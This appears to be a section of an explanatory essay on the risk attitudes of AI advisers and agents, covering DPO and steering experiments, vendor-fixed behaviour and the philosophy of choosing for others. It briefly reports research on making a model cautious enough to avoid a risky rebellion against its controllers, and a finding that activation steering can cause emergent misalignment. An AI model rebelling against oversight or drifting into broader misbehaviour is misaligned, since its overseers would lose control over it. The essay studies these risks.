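A deployer may want one model that adapts to each user's description. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models handle simple versions of this task reasonably well but do worse on more complex economic decisions. They report that direct preference optimization (DPO) can help, mainly with how models treat losses.

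An earlier version by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) shows how large the changes were. It tested two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 invented people, half of them women. When asked directly, Llama called 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Yet when it chose between gambles and sure sums on their behalf, the risk attitudes fitted to its choices were almost identical for men and women, so the labels hardly affected what it chose.

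The researchers labelled each person in the training data using the model's own guess. They paired a statement that fitted the label with one that didn't, such as a liking for risky bets and a preference for safe ones, and used DPO to train the models to favour the one that fitted. They then tested the models on new invented people, including a cautious accountant who avoids risk in both gains and losses.

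Training mostly moved the estimates for such cautious people in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Taken at face value, Llama's average estimates before training imply that it would accept, on their behalf, a coin toss that won $100 or lost up to about $290. After training, the limit was still about $245. OLMo's limit was about $101 both before and after training, which is still more than most cautious accountants would risk to win $100.

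The training did no detectable damage to general ability. Llama scored 67.9% on a broad test of academic knowledge before training and 68.0% after. The labels are a more serious concern because they came from a model that called nearly all women cautious. Training on them could teach a model to give a woman safer advice than she wants. Labels based on real people's choices would avoid this, but the experiment included no real people.

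### Steering a model's internal activations

Some researchers try to change a model's attitude while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers add another list, called a steering vector, to these activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how to make a steering vector for impatience. The researcher gives the model a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, then records the activations at the answer each time and takes the difference. The study uses 250 samples for each vector. A risk vector could be made the same way from pairs of safe and risky answers.

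The method is attractive because a deployer could in principle adjust its strength for each user. But it was weaker than training in the one direct comparison for risk. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-8B risk averse about small gambles and then tested it with astronomically high stakes. They wanted to know whether caution about resources could limit the harm from an AI with bad goals by making it prefer cooperation to a risky rebellion.

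| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| Steering vector | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |

Even the best of these methods left the model gambling in about three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that none is yet consistent enough to rely on. A test with £10 bets therefore isn't enough to show an ordinary deployer how a model will treat someone's pension.

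Steering can also be erratic. Earlier work reviewed in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that its effect varies with the concept, the prompt template and the layer of the model, and can weaken when the inputs change. On some inputs, a steering vector can even have the opposite of the intended effect, according to research cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). That paper's title refers to a further danger, that steering for one purpose can cause wider misbehaviour. A method this unreliable is a poor basis for medical or financial advice. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

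### What the vendor has already decided

A vendor's customers can change the prompt, the workflow and sometimes a few settings, but not the vendor's training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements argues that this training prevents a model from making some recommendations. The "feasible set" consists of the recommendations a model can realistically produce after alignment tuning.

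Park measures how far a model must move to change its advice. If it picks one of two options with probability p₀ by default, the distance to an even split is

½ × ln(1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))).

That is 0.51 for a default of 90% and 1.61 for a default of 99%. Park assumes that the vendor's training lets a model move only a limited distance, which varies by topic.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas to test the idea. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing and monitor it or stop to find the source. One option in each dilemma fits the values that vendors publish, such as safety, honesty and privacy, and the other serves a business aim. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal means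 a model that normally favoured the vendor's values chose the business option more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor's values | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before tuning | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after tuning | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

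Reversals also depended on the topic. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases about the welfare of third parties, but never in cases about physical safety or honesty. A company's choice of vendor can therefore determine which trade-offs the company can still adjust.

The comparison between the two Llamas exaggerates the effect of tuning. Before tuning, the model answered almost at random. Even in the ten dilemmas where it favoured the vendor's values, it did so only 58% of the time on average. If its true rate were 50%, it would fall below half in about 44% of repeat tests by chance. Part of its apparent flexibility is probably a lack of firm answers.

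The results also don't support Park's conclusion that better prompting can't help. The deliberately simple prompts described a pressure on the company but, unlike Smolin and Wilder's, didn't tell the model how to weigh the errors. A model that keeps recommending a halt to production despite shareholders' desire for higher profits may also be giving good advice. The dilemmas involve conflicts between values and state no probabilities, so they reveal little about how the models would treat a gamble.

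The study does give good evidence that mild pressure won't change how some commercial models respond on some topics. A company can often get round this by asking the model for a probability instead of a decision. For example, instead of asking whether to stop production, it can ask how likely contamination is to exceed the limit within a month, check such estimates against past cases, and apply its own threshold. The company then weighs the possible errors itself instead of leaving that to the vendor's model.

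A company can also switch to a different model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* finds that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between models that handle risky choices differently, while other stages of training appear to matter little. This conflicts somewhat with the evidence from Ouyang and colleagues that alignment tuning makes models more cautious, so a model's training history is only a rough guide to its attitude to risk. An open model gives the company the most options because the company can retrain it, but the company must then also test it.

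### A few settings or one for each person

Whoever adjusts the system must decide how closely to fit it to each person. Wang and colleagues' questionnaire sorts people into five classes, but their training method can target any utility function. Fitting the system to an individual can also fit noise in that person's answers.

Suppose the investor whose best share in the fund is 25% has savings of £100,000. An adviser can follow its estimate of her best share exactly or round it to the nearest of the three ready-made portfolios described earlier, which have 31.25%, 43.75% and 56.25% in the fund. If the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, following it exactly costs her the equivalent of £100 a year on average, and rounding costs her £76. If the standard deviation is 5 points, following it exactly costs her £25 and rounding costs her £41. Following the estimate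 exactly is better only when the adviser measures her attitude to risk well, and the difference is small either way.

A few fixed classes are also easier to check. A bank can thoroughly test three versions of an adviser, but not a separate version for every customer. Fixed classes work worst for people with extreme attitudes to risk, such as a patient who would accept 100 biopsies to find one cancer when the most sensitive setting assumes 20. Setting an individual threshold for these people is worth the extra effort.

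Inferring a customer's attitude to risk from their profile adds another source of error. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI for Finance* that models' scores for investors' risk appetite varied significantly with attributes such as country and gender. Two customers with the same finances and wishes could therefore get different portfolios. Asking customers directly also gives noisy answers, but they at least have a chance to correct them.

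### Matching the remedy to the cause

The best remedy depends on why the advice is wrong, which the test in the previous section can help to establish.

| Cause | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate them on local cases or improve the model | Needs known outcomes |
| The threshold doesn't suit the users | Move the threshold | Someone must choose the new one |
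| Class weights have inflated the scores | Convert the scores to probabilities, then set a threshold | The vendor may not disclose the weights |
| Users differ widely | Show probabilities or offer a few settings | Users must know what they want |
| A language model's default is too bold or cautious | State the threshold in the prompt, and retrain if that fails | Training may not carry over to other tasks |
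| A language model's advice changes with the wording | Ask it for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model | The probability may be unstable too |
| The vendor's training resists the instruction | Use another model or leave the decision to a person | The vendor's caution may be justified |

Some systems have two faults that cancel out. Suppose a system reports half the true risk and flags patients whose reported risk is above 5%. It flags those whose true risk is above 10%, which is what the hospital wants. An engineer who corrects the probabilities but leaves the threshold at 5% will create a mismatch, because the system will now flag everyone whose true risk is above 5%. She has to raise the threshold to 10% in the same update.

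## Whose risk attitude should the system carry?

A 10% threshold may be what the hospital wants, but it is too high for a patient who would act at 5%. Whether this mismatch is a fault depends on whose attitude to risk should count: the patient's, the doctor's, the hospital's, the developer's or the public's.

### Why no threshold is neutral

If Richard Rudner was right, a developer can't avoid the question by building a system that sticks to the facts. In 1953 he made what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

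Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar choice between two tuberculosis tests. A strict test gives false alarms for 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of infected people. A sensitive test gives false alarms for 10% and misses 1%. If 100 of 1,000 people are infected, the strict test produces 9 false alarms and 10 misses, while the sensitive test produces 90 false alarms and 1 miss. A clinic that chooses the sensitive test accepts 81 more false alarms to avoid 9 misses. This makes sense only if the clinic considers a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, and more data about the tests can't determine how much worse a miss is.

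Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. In 2000, Heather Douglas added that values can enter even earlier. The pathologists in her example examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. People who label scans for an AI system face the same kind of choice, so even a system that reports only probabilities may reflect some of their judgements about which errors are worse.

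Douglas also argues that values can help people decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. A developer who fears missed cancers may lower the threshold for a biopsy, but shouldn't tell a patient with a 5% risk that the risk is 30%.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma asks whom an artificial agent acts for, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system might stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who settles many similar choices at once.

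In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral system that counts every life equally takes it. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. A system that stands in for a human coordinator should therefore be able to choose it too.

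A designer's choice is different because one setting decides every case. Over 1,000 independent choices, the gamble saves about 1,500 people, give or take 47, while the cautious option saves exactly 1,000. For 100 choices, Thoma puts the chance that gambling saves fewer people than the cautious option at under 0.5%. She concludes that designers should make the system risk neutral, because this almost certainly saves more lives.

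The same person could accept both conclusions. Lara Buchak holds that a range of risk attitudes is rational, including the one in her working example, where a person squares the chance of doing better than the worst case. The last column of the table shows how many certain rescues the gamble is worth to someone with that attitude.

| Choice | Saved for certain | Saved on average by gambling | Worth of the gamble |
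|---|---|---|---|
| One rescue | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 independent rescues | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 1,473 |
| 1,000 rescues with a correlation of 0.1 between any two | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 1,230 |
| 1,000 rescues that all succeed or fail together | 1,000 | 1,500 | 750 |

This chooser prefers the certain option for a single rescue and the gamble for 1,000 independent ones. But if all the rescues succeed or fail together, there is an even chance of saving nobody, and she prefers the certain option again. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality therefore depends on the cases being largely independent. It also depends on the probabilities being right. If every centre's software estimates a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, 1,000 gambles save only about 900 people on average.

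The number of cases needed also depends on how much better the gamble is on average. Thoma mentions a version with a 34% chance of saving three people, which averages 1.02 lives saved. Over 1,000 independent choices, that gamble still has about a one-in-three chance of saving fewer people than the certain option. A designer would need to decide tens of thousands of cases before the gamble was very likely to save more.

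Thoma finds serious difficulties with both answers to the proxy problem. One argument for the low-level answer is that reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and a liberal state usually leaves such choices to them. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to use the system and may have to live with the memory of an accident. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a gamble they would have refused. But a designer who gives every user a cautious setting knows the combined result will almost certainly be worse.

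The high-level answer avoids that result and fits the fact that designers decide many cases at once. It also explains why companies would be held responsible, since luck largely determines which users' systems face a dangerous choice. Its drawback is that companies or governments take control of decisions that individuals used to make, and systems sometimes act against the considered judgement of the people they replaced.

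Thoma argues that saying the system acts for both doesn't solve the problem. Someone must first decide whether the system is choosing for one rescue or for thousands, because the right choice may differ between the two. She leaves the answer open, but points out that the standard practice of maximising an average already fits choosing for thousands.

### Should one choice follow the rule for many?

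Some philosophers think that even the human coordinator should gamble. They hold that a moral decision-maker should be risk neutral about value itself, such as the number of lives saved. This goes further than expected utility theory, which allows risk aversion about money.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving them all. Many people would save the 400. If the official faced this choice 100 independent times, always gambling would have only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the certain option. Zhao admits that this alone won't persuade a risk-averse person, who may give that small chance extra weight and may never face the choice again.

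Zhao therefore considers the long series of different risky decisions that a person or a society faces. If the series is long enough, everyone except extremely risk-averse people would prefer taking the option with the highest expected value every time. If that preference should guide each decision, each decision should be risk neutral.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a series of decisions to a single one. A coordinator can reply that she is responsible for this rescue, not for an imaginary policy. Luck also evens out over a series only if no single decision is much larger than the rest. Hundreds of small purchases, for example, can't offset the loss of a pension. Zhao sets aside cases in which someone actively imposes a risk of harm on others, so the argument doesn't directly cover a self-driving car that must choose whom to endanger.

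The argument works better for an AI agent that makes many small decisions for one person. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. One toss has a 50% chance of losing money, but 100 tosses have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall and gain $12,500 on average. Even a cautious user might want an agent that takes every such bet, if she can afford a run of losses.

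### When gains and losses fall on different people

For a designer, many users' risks can average out, but each user still bears her own. Consider 100,000 households like the earlier homeowner's, each paying £300 a year to insure a £200,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of destruction. If they all cancelled on a system's advice, they would save £30 million in premiums and lose about 100 houses, worth £20 million. As a group they would almost certainly come out ahead, but the families who lost their homes would get none of the others' savings. A risk-neutral system would therefore be a poor adviser for these households, however many of them it advised.

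*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) gives an example in which the group faces no risk. Two people each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0, so total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. But if both have the risk attitude in Buchak's working example, each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. An official who respects their attitudes must give up a guaranteed increase in total welfare.

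The example also shows that a regulator can't simply adopt "the public's risk attitude". She could blend people's attitudes into one, giving extra weight to cautious people, and apply the result to the total, as Richard Pettigrew proposes. Or she could work out what each option is worth to each person and add up the results. Here the first method favours the toss and the second rules it out. Mogensen argues that only the second is consistent with respecting each person's attitude to risk.

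In the rescue case, however, concern for each person can favour the gamble. Suppose four residents know that one of them will be in the accident with the certain rescue and the other three will be in the other accident, but they don't know who will be in which. A policy of certain rescue gives each resident a 25% chance of survival, and the gamble gives each 37.5%. The only possible outcomes for each resident are living and dying, so even a very cautious resident should prefer the better chance. An emergency service can therefore defend risk neutrality to the people it serves more easily than an insurance adviser can.

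### Choosing for someone else

Doctors, parents and trustees also take risks for other people. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma considers a patient who can lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble costs 1.8 years on average, but a cautious patient may prefer the certain loss. If her doctor would gamble, there are three views on what the doctor should do:

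- On the permissive view, the doctor may use any reasonable risk attitude, including the doctor's own.
- On the required view, the doctor must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever either of them prefers.
- On the deferential view, the doctor should follow the patient's attitude.

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already defer to patients about how bad each outcome would be, partly out of respect for their autonomy and partly because patients are usually good judges of their own interests. Makins argues that both reasons extend to risk, but that doctors should follow the attitude a patient endorses on reflection. A habitual gambler, for example, may wish he were more careful, and an AI system that learned only from his past choices would copy his gambling habit instead.

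Thoma is less sure, because the case for deference depends on what a risk attitude is. If the patient dislikes risk in itself, taking the gamble is bad for her in one way even if it turns out well. If her caution is only a way of getting what she wants, a doctor who uses a different reasonable method still serves her aims. She might want someone less cautious than herself to choose for her.

Common practice doesn't settle whose risk attitude the system should carry. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis which found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes bolder. Records of such choices would therefore be poor data for training a system to defer to the people it advises.

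A decision-maker often doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk. Buchak thinks the decision-maker should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, an acquaintance might have either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice leaves mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak (2026) links such choices to the question of how to share benefits and burdens among people.

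A cautious default can be expensive. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks that giving the worse half of the possible results five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Someone with that attitude who values every pound equally would treat a 50% chance of £300 as worth £50. A system with that default would therefore choose a certain £60 over the gamble, even though its user might much prefer the gamble.

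Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this kind of default counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of denying them a chance of something better. Assuming that losses matter more is already a form of risk aversion. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone else even if it is worse on average, especially when all the options are bad. For example, a gamble might be someone's only chance of a decent life. The cautious default is therefore most convincing when the safe option is acceptable and the bad outcome would be hard to repair.

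### A copy of the user or a ready-made tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for AI agents. A proxy agent represents its user and should take the risks she would take. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name misrepresents her if it is much bolder or more timid than she is. An off-the-shelf tool only has to get good results, so its developers can give it a single attitude to risk or offer a few versions with different attitudes.

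Retirement investments often work like off-the-shelf tools. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an illustration by the brokerage Charles Schwab, which shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a largest loss of 44%. Clients can compare these figures without describing their risk attitude in a formula, and none of the portfolios on offer is made up entirely of shares.

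Developers have several options between these models. They can let an agent copy its user's attitude to risk within limits, or start with a default that moves only part of the way towards the user's attitude. They can also set different attitudes for different tasks, so that an agent is more careful with savings than with restaurant bookings.

The researchers want agents to benefit their users, stay under their control and behave predictably, but these aims can conflict. An investor who controls every decision might choose the safe option each time and end up with a much smaller pension than she wanted. A proxy acting for her would have to decide whether to follow her caution about each investment or her wish to avoid a poor retirement.

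Whichever model they choose, developers owe users a duty of care. A developer who never tests how an agent handles risk is negligent, and one who knows the agent is dangerous but doesn't take adequate precautions is reckless. The makers of a travel assistant, for instance, could publish how many flights users of each version miss and how long they wait at airports.

Users who make an informed choice take on some of the responsibility, but developers may still have to limit the options. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer a financial agent that might spend all of a client's money on lottery tickets. They give no general limit, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting.

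The proxy model suits decisions that express who the user is and mainly affect her. The tool model is safer when a mistake could hurt other people or when the system can't measure her attitude to risk well, as with the ready-made portfolios.

### Risks to third parties

A user's risk attitude counts for less when the risk falls on strangers, as it does with driving styles, than it does in her own affairs. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people in another car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

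In Thoma's driving example, changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, but she thinks many people would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. She uses the example to show that caution can be reasonable for a driver but not for a designer.

But the passenger risks nothing, so it is hard to see why her aversion to a double death should decide the matter. Staying in the lane exposes the pedestrian to three times the risk that changing lanes would impose on either person in the other car. Concern for the person at greatest risk and concern for the number of deaths both favour changing lanes, even if the choice arises only once.

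Such comparisons depend on risk figures that may not fit the individual. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that rules about when we may impose risks on others should not refer to such figures, because the available estimates are rarely tailored to the particular situation. An estimate of 0.3% might be right for the average pedestrian but too low for a small child. This problem is serious when a car's choice must be justified to one person, but less so for a regulator comparing policies, since errors about individuals matter less if the averages are right.

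Developers can also impose risks on strangers and leave someone else to take the blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Uber had switched off an automatic braking system that investigators said would probably have prevented the crash. Uber's own software delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms, and alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

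Investigators concluded that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who accepted a plea deal. The one-second delay made false alarms less likely but meant the car would brake later in real emergencies, and neither the driver nor the pedestrian had chosen that trade-off. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a human supervisor can fairly share responsibility only if she understands the system and has time to act.

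### One attitude shared by many users

A risk attitude that is harmless in one system can cause problems when many systems share it. Suppose a loan applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting. If ten banks set their own limits on default risk, somewhere between 5% and 20%, she can probably find one that will lend to her. If all ten buy software with a limit of 10%, they all refuse her, even though that limit may be reasonable for each bank. None of them then learns whether people like her would have repaid.

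Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that large numbers of risk-seeking AI agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to compete. They compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves 20 mph over the limit, so careful drivers have to speed to keep up. They warn that decisions once made by millions of people could pass to a few companies that voters can't remove.

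These are predictions, and the researchers don't measure how large the effects would be. Some of the conditions already exist, since three leading language models gave the same investment recommendation to 73% of the invented clients in the earlier experiment. If many investors follow advisers with the same attitude to risk, a fall in prices could lead them all to sell at once, with fewer bold investors left to buy.

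Each investor might have good reason to be cautious if she were the only one selling, but the combined sales would push prices down further and increase everyone's losses. A designer who sets one risk attitude for all of them can't treat their results as thousands of independent gambles, because the shared setting helps make them win or lose together.
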